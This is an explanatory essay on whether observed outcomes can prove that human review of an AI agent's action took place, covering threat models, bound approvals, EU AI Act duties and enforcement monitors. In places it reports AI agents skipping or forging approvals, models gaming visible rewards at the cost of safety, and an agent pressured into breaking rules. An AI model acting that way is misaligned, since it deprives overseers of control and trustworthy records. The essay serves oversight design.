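# Can observed outcomes prove that an AI oversight process actually occurred?

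## What would count as proof that a review took place

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools that can, for example, send an email, move money or change the code on a server. Organisations that run agents often require a person to review certain actions before the agent takes them, which is called human oversight or having a "human in the loop". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents now carry out chains of action too long for people to approve step by step, so oversight needs human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is. An auditor, a customer or a regulator may later want to know whether the review at one of those points happened.

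Suppose an agent may deploy a code change only after a named engineer has approved that exact change. The agent writes a patch that lengthens a timeout in a payment service from 5 to 30 seconds. The engineer might read and approve the patch before the agent deploys it, or the agent might deploy it without asking anyone. In both cases, the servers run the same code and the payments go through, so someone who later inspects only the servers cannot tell whether the engineer approved the patch.

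### The terms

The code on the servers is an *end state*, meaning what an observer can find after the agent has finished. The *history* is the full ordered sequence of events that led there. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the AI company Anthropic, makes nearly the same distinction between the "outcome", which is the final state of the environment, and the "transcript", or trace, which is the complete record of a run. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of its transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In oversight, the observer knows that the reservation exists and needs to find out how it was made. "History" here means the events themselves, whereas a trace is a record of them, and outside a test environment the program that writes the record may leave things out.

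The two deployments are an example of how one end state can have several histories, an old point in the theory of distributed computing. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) uses a model in which a system is a set of possible runs, a global state is an "instantaneous snapshot" of the system, and the same global state can appear in different runs.

A *review* is a person's examination of a proposed action before deciding on it. An *approval* is the recorded decision to allow the action, whether or not it is based on a review. An engineer can approve a patch without opening it, or review it carefully and then forget to click "approve". A *gate* is a component that blocks the action until it receives an approval. The *verifier* is the person or program that later judges from evidence whether the review took place.

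By definition, a review must come before the action it is meant to control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act on the world, calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible. An engineer who reads the timeout patch an hour after it went live may do useful work, but has not carried out the review required under the rule.

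The last item is the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what the agent and its operator (the organisation that runs it) could do, including what they could forge or omit. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sorts the dangers into three groups. Agents or staff inside the system may suppress events or bypass the logger, through malice or misconfiguration. Outsiders may feed the agent documents that contain hidden instructions. Someone may also attack the evidence machinery, for instance by misusing its signing keys or preserving only the harmless records. Brömme adds that the component being judged often reports on itself, and that such a report is not guaranteed to be complete.

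### A criterion of proof

A verifier can rule out any history that is impossible under the threat model or that would not have left behind the evidence the verifier now holds. The evidence proves the review if, and only if, every remaining history contains the review before the action.

The deployed code doesn't prove that a review took place, because the agent could have deployed the same code without asking anyone. Suppose the verifier also finds an entry in an approval log. If the agent can write to that log, it could have deployed without asking and then added the entry itself. That possibility is ruled out if the log is on a separate server, accepts entries only from the engineer's own login, and the agent has no way to get that login under the threat model. Even then, the engineer could have clicked to approve the code without reading it, so the entry would prove that the code was approved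 but not that it was reviewed.

The test above adapts a standard definition of knowledge from computer science, with the verifier as the processor and the review as the fact. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses say that a processor (one machine in a network) knows a fact exactly when the fact holds at every point the processor cannot distinguish from the actual one. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, builds on the same idea to prove that certain records can never settle certain claims, which bears on the later question of whether an outsider can check a record at all.

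Proof in this sense is always relative to a threat model, and a verifier who assumes a lot needs little evidence. Anyone who assumes that the agent never deploys without a review can treat the deployed code itself as proof, but only because of that assumption. A threat model can also be so narrow that no history in it fits the evidence. The evidence then passes the test trivially, and the verifier should conclude that the threat model is missing a possibility.

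To show that no review took place, the verifier needs evidence that fits only histories without one, so failing the test is not enough. Zhao accordingly allows three verdicts on a claim (supported, contradicted and undecidable) and illustrates the third with a log that an operator lost while moving its storage. The log would have held the approval for a certain email. No surviving record shows an approval, but one may have been given and its record lost. Although losing the log is itself a fault, Zhao holds that reporting a violation over the missing approval would be a mistake.

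### The same test in probabilities

Few verifiers ever get certainty, so it helps to have a version of the test that comes in degrees. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which, as Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* defines it, compares how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis with how probable it is under another. Lawyers and forensic scientists know it well: following work by Lempert in 1977, it is now a common measure of the relevance of evidence at trial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. For a review the ratio is

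likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if a review took place) ÷ P(evidence, if none took place)

and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for using it: multiply the odds before seeing the evidence by the ratio to get the odds afterwards.

Suppose that engineers review 95% of the changes a company deploys, so the odds that a given change was reviewed are 19 to 1. The verifier then inspects the end state and finds the new timeout running correctly. If that result is equally likely with or without a review, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. However thorough the inspection was, the verifier's confidence that a review took place still comes entirely from the 95% figure, which somebody had to learn by other means.

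Suppose a mark, such as an entry on the approval server, appears in 99% of reviewed cases and in 0.1% of unreviewed ones. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990. The odds rise to 19 × 990 = 18,810 to 1, a probability of about 99.995%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In a million deployments, the mark appears in 940,500 of the 950,000 that had a review and in 50 of the 50,000 that had none. So about one in 19,000 marked deployments had no review and carries the mark through fraud or accident. A missing mark has a probability of 1% after a review and 99.9% without one, so it lowers the 95% to about 16%.

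This result depends almost entirely on the 0.1%. If an agent that skips the review can forge the mark half the time, the ratio falls from 990 to just under 2, and the probability after seeing the mark is about 97.4%, barely higher than before. If it forges the mark as reliably as honest reviews produce it, the ratio returns to 1. Trials can't easily establish the 0.1% figure. To show with 95% confidence that the mark appears in fewer than one unreviewed case in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 deployments that it knew to be unreviewed, none of them bearing the mark, and an agent that behaved the same during the trial as outside it. The probabilistic version therefore still depends on the threat model, which determines the denominator. The strict criterion is the limiting case in which the denominator is zero.

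The proof needed also depends on how many deployments a claim covers. A verifier may be asked about one deployment or about a claim such as "an engineer reviews every change". If each of 1,000 marked deployments has a 99.995% chance of having had a review, and the cases are independent, the chance that all of them had one is about 95%.

### Four claims that people run together

"A human approves every deployment" can mean any of these:

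1. The operator configured a gate.
2. A system recorded an approval.
3. A named person's key approved this exact action before it ran.
4. The person examined the action.

A configuration file can prove only that an approval gate exists. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gates work in public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office and web tasks. They ran each workflow twice from the same starting content, once with Approve as the human decision and once with Reject, and intercepted the outgoing requests to see whether the protected action went ahead. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, 55 held the action back after Reject and four carried it out. Three of those four never checked the person's choice before answering a customer, queuing a video or publishing a social media post. All four pass a check that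 only looks for a gate in the source. Deng and colleagues picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so their failure rate of 6.8% (95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%) doesn't estimate the rate for n8n workflows in general, but the four failures show that a gate can be present without controlling the action.

A system can also require approval by default without requiring it for a particular change. In December 2025, an outage hit part of Amazon's cloud business after engineers used Kiro, the company's own coding agent, to make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that the agent chose to delete and recreate an environment. The Decoder, citing the same reporting, adds that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such changes normally require. Amazon disputes the story and blames a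 misconfigured role, "not AI". It says the interruption was small and that it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It also told reporters that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting, but that this employee had broader permissions than expected. Whichever account is right, a verifier who knew only Kiro's default setting could not have known whether anybody approved that change.

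A record of an approval can be false. In the fourth of the faulty workflows, the person's rejection did lead to the rejection branch, but that branch then wrote "Status=Approved". Deng and colleagues fixed this by changing "Approved" to "Pending". Zhao gives a subtler example, using records invented for teaching. A firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment before an agent emails a document outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window under a user's account, which records only a click, and the firm's authorization server holds no grant. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy.

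For another email in the same case, three separately written records agree. The authorization server logged the user's approval of a particular recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged a matching delivery at 10:02:15. This is evidence of a *bound approval*, which is valid only for one exact action, identified by its arguments or by a hash of them (a short fingerprint that changes if they change). The binding matters because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, a person who approves a general plan has no chance to catch an error in the details. In the running example, an approval of "the timeout fix" would cover whatever the agent put into the patch afterwards.

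Even an exact approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. In one test, Deng and colleagues had a person approve a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, then let another authorised payment go through first. The agent software still made the transfer in all four approved cases with each of three language models. Brömme notes a separate limit, which is that a signature shows that a specific key signed the record, and can be traced to the engineer only if the engineer alone controls the key.

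None of these records establishes that the person examined the action. According to Zhao, even a complete set of records cannot establish what the approver understood. The four seconds between approval and delivery measure how long the mail system took, not how long the user spent reading before approving.

### What EU law requires

The distinction between these claims matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires both logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products. These requirements apply to an agent that deploys code only if its use or product falls under one of these annexes.

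Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and monitoring its operation. This general duty does not mention approvals. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must identify the people who verified the results.

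Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve each action. The exception is again remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. That rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

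The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. After that, the logs a verifier would examine may no longer exist.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (Council of the EU, final text, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

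When the duties do apply, it will still be unclear what evidence satisfies them. Zhao observes that Article 12 does not name the records that would settle a given claim or say who should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI work together, the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy the article, because they don't capture whether anyone exercised oversight. That is an interpretation, and the article's wording does not require it. For Article 14, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that setting a clear standard for "effective" oversight is an unsolved problem. A company could plausibly have a complete log and a well-designed stop button and still be unable to show that its engineer read the patch.

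People who work on agents give five answers about what evidence to ask for. Some would judge the agent by its result, since the purpose of the review was a good end state. Others think the end state can prove that the review took place, provided the system allows no other way to reach it. A third group holds that only a log whose entries neither the agent nor its operator can alter or remove will show what happened. A fourth wants each action to have a signed approval for its exact arguments, which the system checks before it acts. A fifth argues that an approval on file does not show that anyone reviewed the action, so the reviewers themselves need testing.

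## The view that a good result is what should be judged

A company requires an engineer to read the timeout patch because it wants payments to keep working. Some would say that if payments do keep working, the company has what it wanted and gains nothing by paying for proof that the engineer read the patch. They can accept that working payments don't prove a review took place, but they deny that such proof is worth having.

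### Why results are attractive to judge

Results are easy to check. A program can compare the payment service's error rate before and after a change and give the same answer every time. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of grading by code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, uses code to grade fixes. It runs the project's tests and accepts a fix if the failing tests now pass and no others break. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of how developers build and train agents, gives similar reasons for rewarding a model on its final answer, and adds that scores for individual steps tend to be subjective and inconsistent.

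Grading the steps an agent takes can also penalise good work. Anthropic's engineers found that tests requiring specific tool calls in a set order were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers did not foresee. They advise that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise warns against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, though the grader it suggests still considers whether the agent's steps were safe.

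Anthropic gives the example of a simulated flight booking in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run was scored as a failure, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer. The airline might not call the result good, since the customer gained through a gap in its rules, so anyone who judges by results has to decide whether to count the result for the customer, the airline or both.

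Anthropic still allows for checking some steps. Its sample test for a refund agent checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, as well as that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed. Its warning is about steps that an agent could replace with others just as good. An engineer's approval can't be replaced in that way if the company requires it before deployment.

Required procedures can also become mere paperwork. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports no evidence that more formal, external review is associated with fewer failed changes. Heavy approval processes slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often, which DORA associates with more failures. DORA still recommends that colleagues review each other's changes and record their comments and approvals in the development platform, alongside automated tests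 and monitoring.

The security company StrongDM has dropped human review of code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how its agents write software from specifications and scenarios, run tests and keep going until the code works. The team's rules also forbid people to write the code.

### What regulators have learned

Regulators have long faced the same choice, between performance standards and design standards. A performance standard sets a result and lets each firm decide how to reach it. For example, a government may limit a car's exhaust emissions but leave the engine design to the manufacturer. A design standard prescribes the equipment or method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop where academic researchers and officials from a dozen agencies compared the two. Performance standards let firms look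 for the cheapest solution and adopt new technology. Several participants noted that a prescriptive rule can sometimes be a "fig leaf", because a regulator can require certain equipment without knowing how much safety it provides. Similarly, a company could require engineers to approve every deployment without knowing how many bad patches they stop.

The participants agreed that performance standards work well when regulators can measure the result, for instance with a continuous monitor on a smokestack. For rare catastrophes such as a nuclear accident, firms must use models to predict performance, and one participant feared that firms would interpret those models in their own favour. Design standards might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work. Many rules combine the two. For example, American railway regulators require train cars that absorb the force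 of a crash and also set how much force they must absorb in tests. Several participants preferred performance standards in the vast majority of cases, but the organisers found no systematic study comparing the effects of these standards with those of other rules.

Performance standards also fail when the measurement is poor. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) recounts that Volkswagen's diesel cars apparently detected laboratory testing equipment, and on the road emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits. Regulators found out only after a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. A measure can mislead even when nobody cheats. Early American air bags passed a test that used dummies the size of an average man, then killed children and smaller adults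 in otherwise minor accidents.

Regulators can also set rules for how a firm manages its risks. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend this for AI, building on a 2003 article by Coglianese and Lazer. Each firm must write a plan to identify and monitor its risks, adopt procedures to reduce them and document what it does. The approach suits industries whose products vary too much for uniform rules or tests. Coglianese and Crum think general-purpose AI is one of them, although an AI braking system could still undergo an ordinary brake test. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) explains that such rules also suit rare disasters, because a firm can hardly show that it has made an already rare event rarer.

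There is some evidence that management rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic air pollution in American states with pollution-planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food safety planning rules. They also warn that, without audits, firms may produce the required plans and analyses only as a formality. Regulators who require procedures because they can't measure results therefore need evidence that firms follow the procedures.

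### The case for supervising the process

In AI research, the opposing case starts from *The spectrum* (2022), an essay that the research organisation Ought also published as *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole for good final results. In a process-based system, they divide the task into steps that people can understand, and they supervise the reasoning in each step. Ought uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trust in a process. Its engineers expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts, although they could not first watch many similar telescopes unfold in space.

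Ought argues that when outcomes take a long time to appear, as with policy decisions or forecasts that span decades, collecting data on them can be expensive or even impossible. The timeout patch may show its effects within minutes, but if an agent changes how a company encrypts its customer records, a mistake could stay hidden for years.

The other argument is that AI systems can game the measure they are judged by. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they optimise a measure that doesn't fully separate what is good from what looks good. Ought expects that as systems become more capable, they will raise the measure by whatever means is easiest, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If a company judges an agent by its error rate, for example, the agent could lower the rate by switching off some of the error reports.

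Experiments support part of this worry. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in text versions of small puzzle worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. In several of these worlds, leading models earned a high visible reward but failed on safety, without any training on the task. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, models did well on the hidden score only because they had misunderstood the environment. Further training with rewards did not correct the failures in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The experiments used toy worlds and do not show the same behaviour in agents that write and deploy code.

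*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict Ought, since it ranks graders of final outcomes as the hardest to game and finds that graders of steps can wrongly favor wordier answers. The two differ mostly because they consider different tasks. In a maths problem, the correct answer is the goal, so a grader that checks the answer leaves little to exploit. Ought is concerned with tasks where the measurable result is only a proxy for the goal. This is true of many deployments, where a low error rate doesn't rule out a security hole. Ought also concedes that systems trained on outcomes have beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language.

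### Training on steps and verifying a review

Ought's essay is mainly about how to build and train AI systems, and evidence on that question doesn't settle whether a company can verify that an engineer reviewed a patch. In the best-known result, Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that, in mathematics, feedback on every reasoning step worked better than feedback on the final answer alone. But as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) points out, the graders in such work read text that the model produced. An agent could write "the engineer approved this patch" as one of its steps, and a grader that saw only the text might give it full marks. Because the engineer's review happens outside the model, a verifier needs evidence from there.

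A skipped review is also hard to spot in an agent's steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work still became better at locating the first faulty step. The average gains on agent tasks were 2.5 to 5.4 points, smaller than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents can fail by omitting something, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

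Rewarding an agent for requesting a review may well make it request more of them, though this sometimes lowers the measured outcome. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for step rewards to preserve the best outcomes. At every point, each action with the highest total step reward must also have the best expected outcome. Suppose a company scores a working deployment at 1 if it is immediate and at 0.9 if it waits for an engineer, and sets the step reward at 0.5 for asking and 0 for not asking. The condition fails because asking has the higher step reward but the lower outcome score. A company that insists on reviews has accepted the lower score. Even so, training gives the agent only a tendency to ask, and a verifier looking at one deployment still has to find out whether the agent asked and whether anyone answered.

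### What the review is for

Much of the disagreement stems from different views of the purpose of review. If the only purpose is to improve results, DORA's finding is a strong reason to drop formal approvals, and a company with excellent tests might not need reviews at all. Others want reviews for purposes that good results cannot serve.

One reason is responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation is not ready for it. An engineer who approves a patch can later explain why the risk seemed acceptable, but working code doesn't show who accepted that risk. DORA recommends peer review partly for segregation of duties, which stops one person from making and releasing a change alone. A company may want that protection against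 fraud even in years when nobody attempts it.

Oversight also gives a person the power to refuse. An engineer might reject a working timeout patch because it hides a slow database that the team ought to fix. Four n8n workflows went ahead even after a person chose Reject, but as long as everybody chose Approve, they would have produced the same results as workflows that handled Reject correctly.

Someone who judges by results could reply that unclear responsibility and ignored refusals are bad results too. That is reasonable, but the company then has to know who approved the change and whether a refusal would have stopped it, which it can't learn from the deployed code or the error rate.

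### Harms too rare to show up

Even a company that cares only about results has reason to want reviews, because a run of good results can't rule out rare harms. Suppose an agent makes 300 deployments without review and none causes harm. If each has the same independent probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that all 300 are harmless is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.99%. At 95% confidence, then, the record is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 1%.

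Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of *n* patients has a certain side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*, provided *n* is above about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement when a particular side effect has not been observed in a drug trial. For 300 deployments with no observed harm, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a company that deploys 50 changes a day would deploy a harmful one every two days on average.

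| True harm rate | Chance that 300 deployments are all harmless | Harmless deployments needed to rule the rate out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 74% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | about 30,000 |

These figures are reliable only if future deployments resemble past ones. If the company switches to a new model or lets the agent change another service, the old record may no longer apply. The figures also depend on somebody noticing any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thoroughly and for how long a trial's researchers looked for side effects. The 30-second timeout might cause trouble only when a bank's server stalls on the busiest shopping day of the year, so 300 deployments without incident in spring would be poor evidence that the timeout is safe.

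The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that reviews help. Suppose one unreviewed deployment in 10,000 causes serious harm and a review halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 470,000 deployments with review and as many without. DORA's finding about ordinary failed changes therefore doesn't show whether reviews prevent disasters, and few companies could find out from their own results. They have to reason about how a disaster might happen and whether an engineer reading the patch would notice the problem, or test the engineers separately. A company that relies on reviews to prevent disasters also has to check that they take place, because it could easily go a year without a disaster even if they had stopped.

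## The view that an outcome proves the review when no other route leads to it

Suppose the company sets its servers to refuse any patch the engineer has not approved, so the agent can no longer deploy the timeout patch without asking. The running code is now evidence that the engineer approved it, since it could not have got there otherwise. Security engineers have reasoned this way since the 1970s. They accept that an end state can't show that a step happened if the same state can be reached without it, so they try to build systems in which the step can't be skipped.

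### The argument as a graph

Each node below is a status that one exact patch can have, and each arrow is a step that the system allows:

draft → submitted → approved → deployed

The agent writes a draft of the patch and submits it. The engineer approves it or sends it back from "submitted" to "draft". The deployment service installs only approved patches. If each step is drawn as an arrow between states, any history of the patch is a path along these arrows, starting at "draft".

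In graph theory, node A *dominates* node B if every path from the start to B crosses A. To find out whether "approved" dominates "deployed", delete "approved" with its arrows and look for a path that still gets from "draft" to "deployed". There is none, because the patch can now only go back and forth between "draft" and "submitted". The verifier can therefore argue:

1. The patch is in the state "deployed".
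2. Every path to "deployed" crosses "approved".
3. So the engineer approved the patch before the agent deployed it.

Anyone with access to the servers can check step 1, but step 2 is a claim about how the company built the system, which nobody can confirm by inspecting the running code.

Suppose payments fail one night while the engineer is asleep, and the company then adds an emergency command that deploys a submitted patch immediately. The graph gains one arrow, from "submitted" to "deployed". With "approved" deleted, the path draft → submitted → deployed remains, so step 2 is false and the proof fails. It fails even if nobody has ever used the command, because the servers run the same code as before and the verifier can't tell from them whether anyone has used it.

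*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates the deletion test for agents whose developers have laid out their steps as a graph. The program reads the graph from any of four common agent frameworks, removes every node that stands for a human step, searches for a path from the start to a sensitive tool, and prints the path if it finds one. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and all the structural checks together took about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 nodes. Ten of the 18 sample workflows had no human step, though some of those ten did such low-risk work that they arguably didn't need one. Xavier and colleagues wrote the samples themselves and included known mistakes, so the count doesn't estimate how often real companies leave the step out.

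Passing this test doesn't prove that the named engineer approved, which the running example requires. If one branch goes through the engineer and another through a support clerk, every path includes a human step, but neither person's node dominates "deployed". To prove that the engineer approved, the verifier has to run the test with only the engineer's node deleted. That node must also represent approval, not just a request for it. Three of the faulty n8n workflows that Deng and colleagues found sent a question to a person and then continued regardless of the answer. A graph of such a workflow passes the test because every path includes the question.

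### Where the idea comes from

In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that existing systems could not withstand a malicious user and that adding controls afterwards could not make them secure. The study is the usual source for the *reference monitor*, a component that stands between programs and the resources they want to use. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), which adapts the idea to agents that manage cloud servers, lists three properties of such a monitor: it mediates every request, nobody can tamper with it, and people can verify that it works. In the graph, a monitor with these properties is a node that every path to the resource must pass through.

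Anderson also explained why testing can't establish that no other route exists. At the time, "tiger teams" tried to break into systems to find their flaws. No team was known to have failed, but Anderson wrote that if one did, the only conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown. In the same way, a company whose testers can't deploy a patch without approval has learned only that those testers didn't find a route.

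Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made the requirement a design principle called *complete mediation*, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority. The principle covers startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. This matters for the timeout patch because restoring a server from a backup or rolling back to last week's version also puts code into production, and a graph of the normal release process probably leaves both out. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that people don't notice unwanted access paths during normal use, because normal use seldom includes attempts to take them. They recommended keeping the mechanism small enough for people to inspect line by line.

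Clark and Wilson's 1987 integrity model came from commercial accounting, where fraud and error were a greater worry than secrecy. Users may change protected data only through approved "transformation procedures", and the system must block every other way to change it. Someone must certify that each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another, so data that start out valid stay valid however many procedures people run. A verifier can therefore check each procedure once instead of tracing every path. For deployments, the valid states could be those in which every running patch has an approval from someone other than its author. Installing an approved patch preserves that condition, but the emergency command breaks it. The model also requires separation of duty, which DORA recommends for code changes too, and a log that procedures can only add to.

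In work published in 2000, Fred Schneider studied which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and stop it. As *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) summarises the result, such monitors enforce *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired later. "No deployment before approval" is a safety property, since the monitor can stop the run just before the forbidden deployment. "An engineer eventually looks at every deployed patch" is not, because an engineer could still look at an unchecked patch at any later time. To enforce later inspections, a company has to add a deadline, which gives the monitor a moment at which to act.

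*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds an agent's action in a staging area and releases it later, and notes that being able to delay actions strictly enlarges the set of rules a monitor can enforce. The monitor must tell the agent when it refuses a held action, or the agent will carry on as if the action had taken place.

### Approval before deployment is a property of histories

The graph treats "approved" as a status that the patch passes through. On the servers, however, only the code is visible, and the rule concerns the order of events that put it there. Four short histories make the difference clear:

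| History | Code on the servers | Rule kept? |
|---|---|---|
| submit, approve, deploy | new timeout | yes |
| submit, deploy | new timeout | no |
| submit, deploy, approve | new timeout | no |
| submit, reject | old timeout | yes |

Three of these histories leave identical code on the servers, but only one follows the rule. Checking for an approval as well isn't enough, because the third history includes one that came too late.

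Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write out a rule of the same form for refunds, which an agent may issue only after checking the policy. With deployments in place of refunds it becomes

(¬deploy U approve) ∨ G ¬deploy

where ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "at every step". In words, either there is no deployment until an approval happens, or there is never a deployment. The second half is necessary because "until" on its own requires the approval to happen at some point, and a patch that the engineer rejects and nobody deploys breaks no rule.

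The formula covers only the first deployment. After a single approval it permits any number of deployments, of any patch. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, avoid this with rules that compare the details of events. In their notation the rule for patches would be

Before(deploy(patch = p), True, approve(patch = q), p == q)

which means that whenever the agent deploys a patch p, an approval of that same patch must have come earlier. Even this version has a gap. If the company approves the patch in March, removes it in April and redeploys it in June, the March approval still satisfies the rule. A company that wants a fresh approval each time must write that into the rule as well.

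A policy can easily put approval and deployment in the wrong order. Xavier and colleagues' sample policy "Deploy approval" is printed as "tool:deploy -> F tool:approve". In their notation, this requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. An agent could deploy its first patch without any approval, and the monitor would report nothing.

A monitor can turn the rule about histories into a rule about states by storing one extra value for each patch. The value starts as "waiting" and can change only once. An approval changes it to "approved", and a deployment without prior approval changes it to "violated". The state of the whole system is then the code on the servers together with the stored value. Of the three histories that installed the new timeout, the first now ends in "new timeout, approved" and the other two in "new timeout, violated". A verifier who can read the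 stored value, and knows that only the monitor can write it, can tell from the end state whether the approval came in time.

If the monitor also blocks deployment while the value is "waiting", no history reaches "violated". The fact that the code is running is then enough to prove the approval, so the verifier doesn't need to read the value. This is the domination argument again, with the monitor removing every path that avoids "approved". A monitor that only observes can't block those paths, so its stored value must be preserved until someone checks it.

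The monitor may also lose its memory, for instance when it restarts. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that systems refuse access unless they have a reason to grant it, because people quickly notice when access is wrongly refused but may never notice when it is wrongly granted. By that principle, a restarted monitor should set every patch to "waiting". Some engineers would have to approve a patch twice, which is annoying, but the outcome would still prove that the review occurred.

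### Tests on language-model agents

Xiao and colleagues built monitors of this kind and tested them on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow a written procedure. They used 40 tasks in each of seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a university, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks on which the system correctly stopped it.

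| Set-up | Success | Safety | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Monitor with temporal rules | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Written instructions made the agent safer but also made it refuse many actions the procedure allowed, and the second language model refused even more. The monitor avoided most of these refusals because it blocked only actions that broke a rule and gave the reason, often including the step the agent still had to take. With a weaker model as the agent, safety fell from 94% to 45% under written instructions but stayed at 98% under the monitor. Even with the monitor, the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks (68%).

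The university scored lowest on safety, at 83%. Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent there made a permitted change to a target, which the benchmark couldn't distinguish from the forbidden change because it scores outcomes. If so, the monitor was right and the benchmark's score was wrong.

Kamath and colleagues check the model's next action against the rules while the model is still composing it. Their program translates the rules and the events so far into logical formulas, then uses an automated solver to check whether the proposed action is compatible with them. If it isn't, the model must try again. They prove that if a history complies with the rules so far, it will still comply after any action the program allows. They tested the program on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, another customer-service benchmark, and on 34 tasks in which a simulated customer pushes the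 agent to break the rules.

With the checks, every run followed the rules. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks, 70% of the airline tasks and only 24% of the retail tasks with a manipulative customer, where it completed the harmful request 29% of the time. The checks didn't make the agent less useful, since the share of ordinary retail tasks completed within the rules rose from 77% to 80%.

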